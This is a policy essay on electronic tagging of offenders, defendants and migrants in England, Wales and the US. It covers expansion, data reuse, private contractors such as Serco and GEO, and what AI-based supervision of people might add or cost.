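AI supervision of ordinary people will probably cause little of the physical discomfort and visible stigma that people wearing electronic monitors describe, and less disruption to work if it imposes no curfew. People will probably still worry about mistakes and penalties, and still keep well inside limits that nobody has explained. Both effects should be mild if the system can only offer advice and its users believe that. They should grow with the size of the penalty and with people's uncertainty about what triggers it, even if operators rarely punish anyone.

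People under AI supervision would probably find it harder to guess the limits than people who wear a tag. A tag wearer can stand at the edge of a permitted area and learn roughly where the boundary is. Someone whose messages are reviewed by AI can't safely test how angry a message can be before the software flags it, and an update could suddenly change the limit. More people would then give up lawful conduct that might look wrong, an effect researchers have also studied in the general public.

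The burden would fall unevenly. In San Francisco, half of the people with both mental health and substance use disorders received a non-compliance report, compared with 26 percent of the others. People with unstable housing, irregular work or poor health would produce more gaps and odd patterns for a system to interpret, so they would have more to explain and more reason to worry. Someone with a settled routine and a reliable phone might barely notice the same system. The people who design and approve such systems are more likely to live like that, so their own experience of testing one would be a poor guide to how it affects everyone else.

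## How did tagging spread to new groups and new uses?

The number of people wearing tags in England and Wales has roughly doubled since 2021. Some of the growth may be net widening, which means using an alternative to prison on people who would not have gone to prison. Some of it is mission creep, which means extending monitoring to people or purposes beyond the original ones. Mission creep can also happen without new wearers, when officials reuse the data. For example, police can use location data collected to enforce a defendant's bail conditions to investigate an unrelated burglary.

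### From offenders to defendants and migrants

England's first trial of tagging, in 1989, involved defendants on bail. The national schemes that followed in 1999 were for offenders, either as part of a sentence or as a condition of leaving prison up to two months early. The national schemes took in defendants and migrants later. By the end of September 2026, people serving a court sentence in the community made up only 15 percent of the caseload.

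Most of the recent growth began with a program that HM Prison and Probation Service launched in January 2021. That September, the government committed to raising the number of tagged people from around 13,500 to 25,000 by 2025. The National Audit Office lists the groups added during this expansion.

| Start | New group |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Offenders in England whose community sentence bans them from drinking |
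| April 2021 | People on probation for theft, burglary or robbery, in some police areas |
| August 2021 | Migrants on immigration bail in England, under new legislation |
| November 2021 | Prison leavers with alcohol conditions, first in Wales |
| August 2023 | Prison leavers at risk of committing domestic abuse, in some areas |
| July 2025 | Perpetrators and alleged perpetrators of domestic abuse, under protection orders |
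| March 2026 | Defendants likely to get a suspended prison sentence |
| September 2026 (planned) | Many more prisoners, released earlier than before |

Each step was small and added a group that resembled one already wearing tags. Most of the additions are easy to defend individually, but the list starts with drinkers convicted of crimes and by July 2025 includes people who have only been accused of abuse.

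The service recorded about 13,400 tagged people in January 2021 and 28,700 in March 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in mid-2025 the Ministry of Justice stopped counting people "fitted" with a device and began counting people "assigned" one. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring MI Publication, England and Wales* (2025) gives 23,977 people on 2 June 2025 under the old definition. The count four weeks later, under the new definition, was 25,533. The caseload then grew by about 330 a month until April 2026, so the change of definition probably added about 1,200 people, or 5 percent.

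The larger doubt is about people who are supposed to be monitored but are not. *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the ministry put their number at about 5,450 in July 2026. Some of them never had a tag, so the caseload never included them. Even if we subtract all of them from the March figure, it is still over 70 percent higher than in January 2021.

The ministry's forecast of up to 22,000 more tagged people a year from 2027 consists of about 13,000 leaving prison, 8,000 on court bail and 1,000 on community orders. They would not all wear tags at once. The number at any one time is

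people starting each year × average time on the tag, in years.

Orders now last roughly four months on average, judging by the Ministry of Justice's counts of new orders and of people monitored. At that length, tagging 22,000 more people a year would add about 7,300 to the number monitored at any one time (22,000 × 4/12), an increase of about a quarter. Many of the new tags would be worn for less time. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, many prisoners will leave prison after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until the 40 percent point. Someone serving three years would wear one for about ten weeks.

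### Would these people have been free anyway?

San Francisco is the best-documented case of what may be net widening. In January 2018 a California appeals court ruled in Humphrey that judges setting bail had to consider what a defendant could afford and choose the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public and bring him back to court. The ruling mentioned electronic monitoring as one such condition.

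Skog and Lacoe (2022), in *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco*, counted 89 releases on a tag in 2017, 566 in 2018 and 1,659 in 2021. They attribute the growth less to written policy than to individual judges responding to two events, the pandemic and a bail ruling. During the pandemic, the county released more people to keep the jail from filling up. California's Supreme Court affirmed the bail ruling in March 2021 but gave courts no guidance on how to apply it (Lacoe, Skog and Bird, 2021, *Bail Reform in San Francisco*).

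Whether this was net widening depends on where the defendants would have been without a tag. Smith and Robson report that, out of every 100 filed cases, the number released to intensive supervision or tagging rose from 14 to 28. The number detained fell from 25 to 22, and the number released on cash bail fell from 22 to 14. If we simply match the gains to the losses, three of the 14 additional people would otherwise have been in jail, and 11 would have been released anyway, eight on cash bail and three on some lighter form of release.

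The true share could be lower. These are net changes, so people moving in opposite directions can cancel each other out. After the ruling, judges may have freed poor defendants who would once have stayed in jail because they couldn't afford bail, while detaining others who would once have paid it. The figures also include people under intensive supervision without a tag. And the people on tags were mostly serious cases: 85 percent faced felony charges, and of those who had a standard risk assessment, more than 65 percent were in the highest category. Many of the new wearers would probably have been free otherwise, but nobody has a reliable figure.

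For those people, the tag could lead to jail. Most people on pretrial tags in San Francisco in 2021 failed to complete the program because they were arrested again, missed a court date or broke a rule. Of those who failed to comply, 60 percent were back in custody within a week. A tag could also delay release. If a judge ordered home detention or a curfew, the sheriff's office held the defendant until it had confirmed that he had somewhere to live.

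*Not an alternative* (Sanders, 2023), an essay for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, gives a more extreme example. Harris County, Texas, went from 27 people on tags in 2019 to nearly 4,000 in 2021, yet by October 2023 its jail held more people than before the expansion. Arrests and court backlogs also affect the jail population, so this does not prove that no tags replaced jail places. But if most of them did, something else must have filled thousands of places in the same few years.

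English law used to guard against net widening by letting a court tag an adult on bail only if it would otherwise have refused bail. Section 44 of the Sentencing Act 2026, in force since 22 March 2026, drops that requirement for defendants who may well get a suspended sentence but have no real prospect of going straight to prison. The court can now tag such a defendant if, for example, it has substantial grounds for believing that without the tag he would miss court, commit an offense or interfere with witnesses. The conditions are stricter if he faces only minor charges.

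The new section lets courts tag people in these cases whom they previously had to release without a tag, because the old condition is now only one of several that allow tagging. The London barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row describes the section as "a presumption against" tagging, which is accurate in form, since the section forbids a tag unless the court finds that one of the conditions applies.

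The Ministry of Justice's *Circular No. 2026/01* (2026) explains that the change was made because the same Act makes it harder to jail these defendants before trial, and the old test would have let courts tag few of those they now had to release. Some of the new wearers would therefore have been in jail under the previous law, and others would have been at home without a tag. It will be hard to tell how many are in each group, because courts no longer have to decide whether they would have refused bail.

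### New uses for the location trail

Tagged defendants in San Francisco had to agree that the sheriff could share their GPS data with "other criminal justice partners". Any other law enforcement agency could get the data by asking, without a warrant. According to a 2022 lawsuit by three defendants, people first learned of this rule in the tagging contractor's office, with no lawyer present, and anyone who refused to sign went back to jail.

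The sheriff received four requests for location data in 2019, 41 in 2020 and 179 in 2021, according to a plaintiffs' filing reported by Law360. Releases on a tag grew by only about half over those two years, too little to explain a 45-fold rise in requests. More likely, investigators learned that the data existed and was easy to get.

A federal judge barred the sharing in February 2024. In *Simon v. City and County of San Francisco* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of the ban. By then San Francisco's judges had begun reading the condition aloud in court, and defendants agreed to it with a lawyer present. Two of the three appeals judges thought this probably made the sharing lawful. The third dissented, arguing that the sheriff had taken over a power that belonged to the courts. The ban remained only for defendants tagged under the old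 procedure, four of whom were left when the court heard the case.

The plaintiffs also wanted the sheriff to delete each person's location records when their case ended, according to the ACLU of Northern California, the civil liberties group that helped bring the suit. The lower court declined to order the deletion.

In England and Wales, the program for tagged thieves and burglars has matched their location trails against reported crimes from the start. In March 2026, only 702 of the 16,264 people with GPS devices were in this program. Most of the others leave the same kind of trail, so extending the matching to them would require a decision and perhaps a new legal basis, but few new devices. The prison and probation service is already building its own version of the matching software, which it hopes to offer to every police force from September 2027.

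It also plans to pilot a tag that reacts to a person instead of a place. A victim of domestic abuse or stalking would have a device linked to the offender's GPS tag, and the system would raise an alert if he came within a set distance of her. Spain, Italy and Australia already use such systems. They could protect a victim at work or on a train, where a fixed exclusion zone around her home wouldn't cover her. But the system has to collect her location as well as his, even though she has done nothing wrong. The boundary also moves with her, so the offender can't know where it is unless the system warns him, and a warning could reveal that she is nearby.

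### Quarantine wristbands

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments put electronic bands on people who were not suspected of any crime. From March 2020, travelers arriving in Hong Kong had to wear a wristband paired with a phone app during two weeks of home quarantine. They first walked around their home so that the app could record the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other signals there. If the signals changed, the app could alert the authorities. Leaving home could bring a fine or up to six months in prison.

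Other governments used bands more selectively. Singapore required them from August 2020 for travelers quarantining at home. South Korea reserved them for people who had broken quarantine, and anyone who refused a band had to move to a government facility at their own expense. Kentucky officials used the ankle monitors they already had for criminal cases. In July 2020, they put monitors on a couple after the wife, who had tested positive, declined to sign a quarantine agreement.

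These cases show that a government can extend tagging to ordinary people within weeks if the danger seems great enough and the order is short. They provide little evidence about whether the bands worked, because governments introduced the bands alongside border closures, phone calls and home visits. They also don't show that people would accept monitoring for years, since a traveler in Hong Kong, for example, knew the date the band would come off.

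Singapore also had a contact-tracing system for the general population, TraceTogether, which recorded when people's phones or tokens had been near each other. Ministers had said they would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, less than a year after the system launched, the government told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited such use to seven categories of serious crime.

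### Why expansion is easy

In England and Wales, tagging costs an average of £4,900 per person a year, while a prison place costs over £50,000. By a rough calculation, a tagging program breaks even if about one wearer in ten would otherwise have been in prison (4,900 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.1). It would still look affordable even if the other nine were all cases of net widening. The real threshold is higher because having one fewer prisoner saves much less than the average cost of a place, as the building and most of the staff remain. The £4,900 also excludes court and police costs. Police chiefs estimate that the coming expansion will cost their forces about £20 million a year. The ministry that wants more tags doesn't pay this from its own budget, so expansion looks cheaper to it than it is.

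Prison crowding makes expanding tagging more urgent. One early-release scheme let out 48,931 prisoners in England and Wales between September 2024 and October 2025, and ministers can defend early release more easily if the prisoners are tagged. San Francisco's judges faced similar pressure during the pandemic, when they had to keep people out of jail but were still accountable for what those people did.

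Fear of blame probably matters too, though it is hard to measure. If a defendant released without a tag kills someone, the judge may be in the news for weeks, whereas tagging 50 people who would have behaved anyway attracts no attention. Tagging is therefore safer for the judge even when it does little for the public. It isn't perfect protection, since the man charged with the Chicago train attack was already on electronic monitoring.

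Each expansion makes the next one easier. When the Home Office wanted to tag more migrants, the contracts, monitoring center and devices were already in place. The ministry wrote its current contracts, which run until 2030, to allow for growth. The 2021 target was for the number of people wearing tags, which also gave officials a reason to look for suitable groups.

### Does tagging ever shrink?

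Some tagging programs have ended, although critics of surveillance often say that it only expands. Hong Kong stopped using wristbands on arrivals when it ended their quarantine in September 2022, and on infected people when it ended isolation orders in January 2023. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried tagging as an alternative to prison from 2010 to 2012 and then let the law behind it lapse.

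In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot of GPS tags for asylum seekers who had arrived by irregular routes such as small boats. The pilot covered up to 600 people and ended in December 2023. In March 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Home Office had broken the law by failing to assess properly how intrusive the tracking was.

Numbers can also fall without a scheme ending. The Ministry of Justice counted 4,627 people on immigration monitoring in England and Wales in November 2025 and 4,041 in September 2026. Removing expired records may explain part of this 13 percent drop. The American immigration agency also monitors far fewer people than at the peak, but it has moved many of them to ankle monitors.

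The schemes that ended, the quarantine orders and both pilots, had an end date or a purpose whose end everyone could see. No other institution had come to depend on them, whereas England's prisons would overflow if the government withdrew tags from everyone released early. The data could outlast the scheme. The Home Office still held location records from the asylum pilot when the regulator ruled on it, and Singapore said it had deleted its contact-tracing data after the pandemic, except for the records in the murder case.

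### What to expect once the system is installed

An institution that installs AI supervision for one group will probably extend it to similar groups within a few years, unless the law prevents this or sets an end date. The incentives to expand don't depend on the people monitored being offenders. Adding a person would cost even less than with a tag if the sensors were already in phones, cars or office computers. A manager or head teacher could also expect more blame for one serious incident caused by an unmonitored person than for monitoring hundreds of people unnecessarily. Expansion might be slower, though, without prison crowding or another shortage to encourage it.

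The data will probably be reused first, since this requires no new equipment and the people affected may never hear about it. Requests for San Francisco's GPS trails multiplied within two years. Recordings of speech, messages and computer work would interest many more people than GPS trails do, including insurers, divorce lawyers and tax inspectors.

Something close to net widening could happen to people who do not face prison. A company might introduce AI supervision as an alternative to firing employees for misconduct, or a school as an alternative to excluding pupils. If San Francisco is a guide, many of the people supervised would have kept their job or school place anyway.

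## What happens when private companies run the monitoring?

An employer or school that wanted AI supervision would probably buy it from a company, as many governments do with tagging. In England and Wales and in the American immigration program, companies supply the devices and watch the wearers, while public officials order the monitoring and decide on punishment.

| Task | England and Wales | US immigration program |
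|---|---|---|
| Ordering the monitoring | Courts, prisons, the Parole Board or the Home Office | ICE |
| Supplying the devices | Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring | BI Incorporated |
| Fitting, home visits and monitoring | Serco | BI Incorporated |
| Deciding on a sanction | Police, probation, the Home Office or a court | ICE |

The Ministry of Justice replaced eight supplier contracts with two in 2023. The National Audit Office values the new contracts at £330 million for Serco and £175 million for Allied, including a possible extension from 2030 to 2032. Antony King, the Serco manager responsible for tagging, told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that probation services run most tagging in western Europe, while North America has a mixture of public and private providers (*Investigation into electronic monitoring*, 2025).

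The companies influence who gets reported, though they can't send anyone to prison. Serco's system produces more than 20 types of alert, and its staff decide which to report as breaches. In the American program, according to Middle East Eye, BI's staff gave a "strike" to anyone who was not at home for a check-in or lied about their whereabouts. Three strikes brought closer monitoring and a report to an ICE agent, who could detain the person. Closer monitoring can mean a more expensive device, so BI may earn more from the people it reports. Its case workers seem to have been too busy to take advantage of this, as they had trouble monitoring up to 300 people each, and one recalled being asked to make 12 home visits in a day.

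The prison and probation service in England and Wales plans to explore whether the companies that run tagging could handle enforcement for minor breaches themselves, to reduce the workload of probation and police officers. A company could then both report breaches and penalize them.

### Meeting the target without fitting the tag

Serco's target is to make up to two attempts to fit an adult's tag by midnight on the day after it receives the order, in 95 percent of cases. It met the target in February 2026, but only 62 percent of the people it visited had a tag after those attempts.

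Counting attempts makes some sense because many visits fail through no fault of the fitter. King told the Lords that many orders reach Serco after four in the afternoon, so its staff visit at nine or ten at night, when they are less likely to succeed. If the ministry penalized Serco for every failed visit, the company would be paying for other people's lateness and typing errors. But under the target, Serco gets as much credit for visiting an empty house as for fitting a tag.

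The target also meant that no one had to agree on how often fitting succeeded. King said that Serco had tagged about 84 percent of people in one month of summer 2025, and about 94 percent of those it could tag as they left prison. The 84 percent figure is far above the 45 percent reported earlier for all of 2025. It may include visits after the standard two attempts, or that month may have been unusually good. The prison and probation service began routinely reporting the success rate only in May 2026, two years after Serco took over.

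Serco does have another reason to tag people, because it is paid partly according to how many people it monitors. This payment arrangement has caused worse problems than the target has.

### Bills for people who were not wearing tags

In 2005 the government awarded tagging contracts in England and Wales to Serco and another security company, G4S. The companies charged for each day they monitored a person. In 2013 the government announced that auditors had found charges for people who had gone back to prison, left the country or never worn a tag, and for a few who had died. Some charges had continued for months or years after monitoring stopped. According to an official memorandum from 2024, quoted in Probation Matters' blog post *We start with this* (2025), both companies overcharged the ministry.

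A supplier paid for each day a record stays open loses money by closing it promptly. The ministry could not easily notice delays because the companies kept the records.

Serco repaid the ministry about £70 million in a 2013 settlement, and G4S repaid more than £100 million in 2014. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, later reached deferred prosecution agreements with a subsidiary of each company. These agreements suspend a prosecution while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Serco's subsidiary agreed to pay £19.2 million in 2019, and G4S's subsidiary agreed to pay £38.5 million in 2020. The agreements covered frauds that hid the size of the companies' profits from the ministry, not the bills for people without tags. Prosecutions of former executives at both companies collapsed.

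Both businesses are central to the system again, since Allied's tagging company is the former G4S business. King told the Lords that Serco had changed and that overcharging could no longer happen. Baroness Hughes, a member of the committee, replied that she suspected Serco would have said the same at the time of the fraud.

The ministry now has its own staff in Serco's monitoring center, with full access to the company's systems, which is better evidence of change. The two sides also spent several months of 2025 agreeing on how to define the number of monitored people and where to get it. That number is still hard to check. In February 2026 the prison and probation service was unsure whether the system was capturing and processing data correctly, and a few months later the clean-up described earlier removed expired orders from the count. The problems with the old contracts arose through records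 of this kind, though an expired record doesn't prove overbilling, because it may never have reached an invoice.

### The cost of changing supplier

Under the contracts that ended in 2024, the prison and probation service had only limited access to its suppliers' data, which made it harder to improve tagging or use it to manage offenders. Even the official statistics come from the contractor's case management systems, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note*.

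In May 2024 Serco took over tagging from another company, Capita, and inherited 1,200 overdue visits to fit, check or remove tags. By October the backlog had grown to 7,000. Early releases from prison had added to the work, many staff were off sick, and Serco had introduced a new computer system before it fully understood how the service operated. The backlog fell below 400 in November, but Serco had postponed the rest of the changeover to clear it. The old and new systems ran side by side until October 2025, 11 months longer than planned.

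The ministry had written 14 performance targets into Serco's contract, but from August 2024 it formally held the company to only four, none of which covered attempts to fit tags on time. Serco missed most of those too. In July 2025 it met the standard for 68 percent of ordinary visits to remove equipment and for only 20 percent of those in tampering cases. Two months later, King told the Lords that Serco was "performing very well" against the interim targets. The public could not check such claims for much of the changeover, because the ministry had stopped publishing tagging statistics for a year while it sorted out the data.

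The ministry says it fined Serco the maximum the contract allowed. It could also end the contract as a last resort, but that would have meant a second changeover before the first was complete, with more than 20,000 people on tags. The delays had already helped push the expansion program £42 million over its £858 million budget, partly because the ministry had to extend the old suppliers' contracts.

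By June 2026 the ministry had agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract, about 15 percent of the contract's original value. Serco had received £10 million of this by March 2026. Up to £6 million is for keeping field staff whom Serco had planned to cut. It had intended to save money by sending one officer instead of two on more visits, which would have nearly halved its field staff, but the delays held this up and the ministry then needed them for the coming expansion. The rest of the money covers delays outside Serco's control and work that the contract left out, such as coping without a new ordering system that the government was late in introducing.

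Serco had a fair claim to some of the money, so these payments are not a reward for failure. But the ministry had to negotiate with a company it could not easily replace. When the Lords asked whether the ministry could bring in another supplier for the extra work, King assumed it could but had to check the contract.

A smaller customer can drop a contractor more easily. Orange County, California, canceled its contract with Sentinel Offender Services in 2013 after finding technical problems with its GPS and home detention systems. The same year, an audit in neighboring Los Angeles County found that one in four of the company's devices used on serious offenders was faulty. Sentinel blamed many of the problems on county staff.

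The prison and probation service has since reduced its dependence on private companies. It owns a data store that has received live data from both suppliers since December 2025, and its own crime-matching software will replace a product from Airbus.

American officials seem to have had similar trouble with a contractor's data. In May 2023 ICE's figures implied that about 183,000 migrants had received ankle monitors in a single week, while the number using the phone app fell by nearly 85 percent. The combined total barely changed, so somebody had probably mixed up the two categories. Prison Legal News suspects that ICE simply repeated the figures its contractor, BI, gave it.

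### From a phone app to an ankle monitor

The shift to ankle monitors in the American immigration program has made money for BI, which is owned by GEO Group, the largest private operator of ICE detention centers. BI's current contract, won in September 2025, is worth up to $1.02 billion over two years. Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (2026) reports that ICE had committed $228.5 million of this by September 2026. GEO's chief executive, George Zoley, told investors that the number of people on ankle monitors had risen from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000, and that "the app is far less expensive than the ankle monitors". He expected more business from Haitians who had recently lost their protection from deportation.

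Kocher, in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*, gives the daily prices as $0.96 for the app and $2.74 for an ankle monitor. Moving one person from the app to an ankle monitor therefore brings in another $1.78 a day. If all of the extra 37,000 people would otherwise have used the app, the shift is worth

37,000 × $1.78 × 365 ≈ $24 million a year.

That is a small part of what BI earns from the program, presumably because ICE also pays for case workers and home visits. The Sahan Journal cites a Washington Post estimate that GEO earned about $3.70 a day for each supervised person. For 181,000 people, this comes to about $244 million a year.

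A larger program would be worth much more to the company than a change of device. In November 2025 GEO predicted that the number of people monitored would rise from 181,000 to 465,000 within two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025). At $3.70 per person per day, the additional 284,000 people would bring in over $380 million a year. Monitoring also has the highest profit margin of GEO's businesses. GEO clearly wanted growth, but ICE decides how many people to monitor, and by February 2026 the program had slightly fewer people than before the forecast.

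Sarah Decker, a lawyer at the Robert and Ethel Kennedy Human Rights Center, told Scripps News that her organization believes profit was "really the reason" for the shift. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denied that money was a factor and said ankle monitors let officers track people more accurately than the app does.

The department's explanation is plausible, since a device locked to the ankle is harder to leave at home than a phone. The order came from within ICE, which told staff in a June 2025 memo quoted by Biometric Update to use ankle monitors "whenever possible" for people they were not arresting. The administration was toughening immigration enforcement in many other ways at the time. GEO would also have had a stronger financial reason to press for detention than for ankle monitors. In 2022 the government paid $142 a day for a detention bed and as little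 as $3 a day for monitoring, according to Axios' *The for-profit detention circle* (2022). The shift therefore shows that a supplier can profit when an agency chooses a more intrusive device, but not that the supplier caused the choice.

### When the wearer pays

In some American counties, the person wearing the device pays for the monitoring. Sentinel helped establish this model in Los Angeles in the 1990s, with fees that varied with the wearer's income. A guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists an installation fee of up to $200 and, for some people released on bond, an activation fee that could reach several hundred dollars (EFF, 2018). Immigrants who used the company Libre by Nexus to pay their bond also paid it a daily fee for the monitor, which did not reduce what they owed on the bond.

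Monitoring fees can turn a minor offense into a jail term. In 2012 Tom Barrett stole a can of beer in Augusta, Georgia, and the court fined him $200 and put him on probation with an ankle monitor. The monitor alone cost about $12 a day, or $360 a month. He could not afford the startup fee charged by Sentinel, the private company running the monitoring, and spent two months in jail.

Charging wearers also removes one of the few financial limits on tagging. A government that pays for its own tags breaks even only if they replace enough prison places. A county that passes the whole cost to wearers saves money if tagging keeps even one person out of jail, so it has little financial reason to ask whether the other wearers need tags. The practice can be reversed, as California showed when it abolished these fees for adults in 2021.

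### The case for private suppliers

A national tagging service needs vans, a 24-hour monitoring center and staff in every region, and a large company can expand all of these quickly. Serco went from monitoring about 20,000 people to more than 26,000 in 16 months without a change to its contract. By March 2026 it was also meeting all 14 of its targets. The figures come from supplier data that the National Audit Office did not audit, and the ministry had eased the targets until February, but the improvement covers too many measures to dismiss. In November 2025 Serco resolved 72 percent of non-compliance events as the contract required, and in March it resolved 95 percent.

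Many of these failures began in the public sector. The prison and probation service estimates that one tagging order in four contains an error. Court staff often type the orders by hand during live hearings, and the new electronic ordering system still had an error rate of around 21 percent in May 2026. The service also acknowledged that it had sometimes been unclear about what it wanted from the new computer systems. No one is in charge of the whole process, so each organization can blame another for a late tag.

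Serco also did some useful work that its contract did not require. Probation staff and the police disliked the breach packs specified in the contract, so the company worked with them on a new version. It also paid for an outside review of how the wider service could work better.

King's main argument for private supply is innovation. He doubts that the public sector could have introduced a new computer system as quickly as Serco did. This is a poor example, because the system needed rework and introducing it hastily added to the backlog. The stronger argument is that contract penalties can work. Serco improved after it changed its leadership and the ministry began to watch it more closely. A government can't fine its own probation service in the same way.

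Nobody knows whether public agencies would have done better. The Swedish programs with good long-term results were publicly run, but they differ from the English ones in so many other ways that their results are weak evidence for public over private monitoring.

### Why AI suppliers would be harder to replace

Suppliers of AI supervision will probably meet their contract targets without showing that anyone behaves better. A customer can easily count how many people the system covers and how fast it processes alerts. To find out whether it has prevented any misconduct, the customer would need a comparison group. Few employers or schools would set one up, and the results might embarrass the supplier.

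Customers would also find it harder to change supplier than the Ministry of Justice did. A 19:00 curfew means the same thing on any company's equipment, but whether a message counts as threatening depends on the supplier's model. A new supplier might flag people the old one had not, and the customer could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or only the software. Governments may be too willing to accept this dependence on suppliers. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that the public sector already depends on a few large technology companies and that the government "appears to be worryingly comfortable with this".

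Suppliers of AI supervision that charge per person would have more to gain from growth than tagging companies do, because they wouldn't have to send someone to fit a device on each new user. They would probably have the most influence over small customers. ICE can decide for itself how many people to monitor, but a head teacher may know little about the product beyond what the salesperson says. Suppliers are also likely to offer more intrusive versions at higher prices. Technology companies have suggested to the Lords committee that cameras in people's homes could be part of tagging, although King said Serco was not discussing this with them.

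The data a monitoring company collects could be worth as much to it as its fees. In December 2025 GEO won a separate two-year contract, worth $121 million, to find suspected undocumented immigrants and report them to ICE, according to Bloomberg Law's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group's Surveillance Work* (2026). GEO already tracks some 180,000 migrants, which gives it an obvious advantage in looking for others, whether or not it uses its monitoring records to do so. In England and Wales the ministry controls the tagging data, and Serco may only process it for the ministry. A company that sells an app directly to employers or families might have much more control over the data, and carmakers have already sold data on how their customers drive. An AI supplier could also use recorded speech and messages to train its next product, which would give it a reason to collect more than the supervision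 requires.

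## Can AI watch and persuade better than a tag does?

AI supervision would differ from tagging mainly in that software would interpret what people do and talk to them about it. In the formal model by Johnson and colleagues, monitoring and intervention consist of an observation, a judgement, a trigger and an action. AI would change all four, but would help much more with some than with others.

### Sensing more than a position

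A system with access to a phone's microphone, camera, motion sensors and typed messages could tell a man waiting for a bus in his former partner's street from a man shouting at her window. The sensors could also correct one another's errors. The man in San Francisco whose monitor never registered him at work might have kept his job if his phone's connection to the factory Wi-Fi had counted as evidence that he was there.

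But these sensors also record people nobody has decided to monitor. A GPS tag follows one person, while a microphone on him also picks up his children, his colleagues and his doctor. In the system Bostrom imagines, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. This limits what a reviewing officer sees, but the system still has to record everything first.

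### Wrong readings and wrong conclusions

A monitoring system can make a measurement error, as when GPS drift puts someone on the wrong side of a boundary, or it can misinterpret an accurate reading, as when it treats a trip to hospital as an escape. Most of the alerts that staff in England and Wales discard seem to be accurate readings of harmless events, so AI can help more by interpreting readings than by making them more accurate.

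AI can make both kinds of mistake. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, and found that about 1 percent of its transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. More than a third of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common for people who paused a lot, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do. Newer programs probably invent less, but a system that listened to a whole country would transcribe so much speech that even a very rare fault would falsely attribute threats to many people.

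Misinterpretation is harder to fix. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. Even if a camera detected every scowl, software that reported each one as anger would often be wrong.

A tester can count measurement errors by walking a known route or reading out a known text. There is no such reference for whether a message is threatening. Developers usually ask people to label examples, and the labelers disagree, partly because they don't know the sender or the history. A supplier's claim of 95 percent accuracy may mean only that its software agrees with the labelers 95 percent of the time. AI can do better if it reads months of a couple's messages instead of one, but this makes it more intrusive,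 whereas a GPS receiver can be improved without intruding more.

AI could also change who sets the test. Johnson and colleagues distinguish a uniform test, which is the same for everyone, from an individual one, which depends on the person and their characteristics. A curfew is an individual test, but a court writes down the hours and the wearer can read them. Software that learned people's routines would set a different test for each person. It would treat being out at three in the morning as normal for a nurse but unusual for a teacher, which would prevent many false alarms. But nobody could read the rule, and it would change as the person's habits did. Someone who had just left a violent partner would look abnormal at a time when they might have good reason not to explain where they were.

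### Sorting the alerts

AI could probably improve tagging most by sorting alerts. Software could check a late return against train delays, match a hospital visit to an appointment letter, and move a high-risk offender whose tag has sent no signal all night to the top of the list. It would need a few extra records but no speech or video, and an official could check its reasoning.

Using AI to filter alerts would help staff focus on the ones that matter, but it would not save much money. The National Audit Office reports that the prison and probation service spends up to £8 million a year on 183 specialist monitoring roles in probation, or about £44,000 each. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is around £27 an hour. If each alert takes five minutes to review, even 3 million alerts a year would cost about £7 million, or 5 percent of the £133 million direct cost of tagging.

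Bostrom suggests in a footnote that ordinary citizens could share the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. At the higher false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a system monitoring 50 million adults would produce about 500,000 alerts a day. With 100 reviewers per alert, each adult would have to review about one recording a day on average.

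The jury's accuracy would also depend heavily on how suspicious the reviewers were. If they judged independently and each wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent recordings, about 3 percent of innocent recordings would get ten votes. If each wrongly flagged 10 percent, about 55 percent would.

### Responding to a breach

AI could phone a wearer within seconds of an alert, ask in any common language what happened, and add the answer to the file. An official might then get this information in minutes, whereas Serco's contract allows up to 53 hours to deliver it.

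Even with AI monitoring, somebody would still have to visit when an offender was not at home. In March 2026 the probation service in England and Wales was short of about 2,200 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office. Between 2023 and 2025, 31 percent of its target appointments with offenders did not take place because staff had too much work. If AI sensors found more breaches than AI sorting filtered out, staff would have even more cases to follow up.

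In *Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis* (2018), Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf proposed automating the response too. Most American prisoners would serve their sentences in a restricted area outside prison, wearing an ankle bracelet that tracked their location and sensors that let computers detect unlawful or suspicious activity. If a wearer tried to escape or commit a crime, a device similar to a Taser would remotely immobilize them with an electric shock. Ordinary prisons would remain for people who had committed the gravest crimes or tried to escape. Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf thought that over 95 percent of American prisons could close.

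Many prisoners might well prefer wearing a device that can shock them to living in a cell. But the device would shock them before anyone had reviewed the alert. If a million people wore one and each had one false alarm every 10,000 days, the system would wrongly shock about 100 people a day.

The British Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) summarizes an October 2024 roundtable where scientists discussed "community-based custody" with new technology. The participants found mixed evidence that particular technologies, including electronic monitoring, change offenders' behavior. They thought the effects depended more on the setting than on what the technology could do, so we should not expect better sensors alone to produce better results.

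### What would it cost to watch 50 million people?

At tagging's price of £4,900 per person a year, monitoring 50 million adults would cost

50,000,000 × £4,900 = £245 billion a year,

which is nearly a fifth of all British public spending. No government would pay this, so until now cost alone has ruled out tagging everyone.

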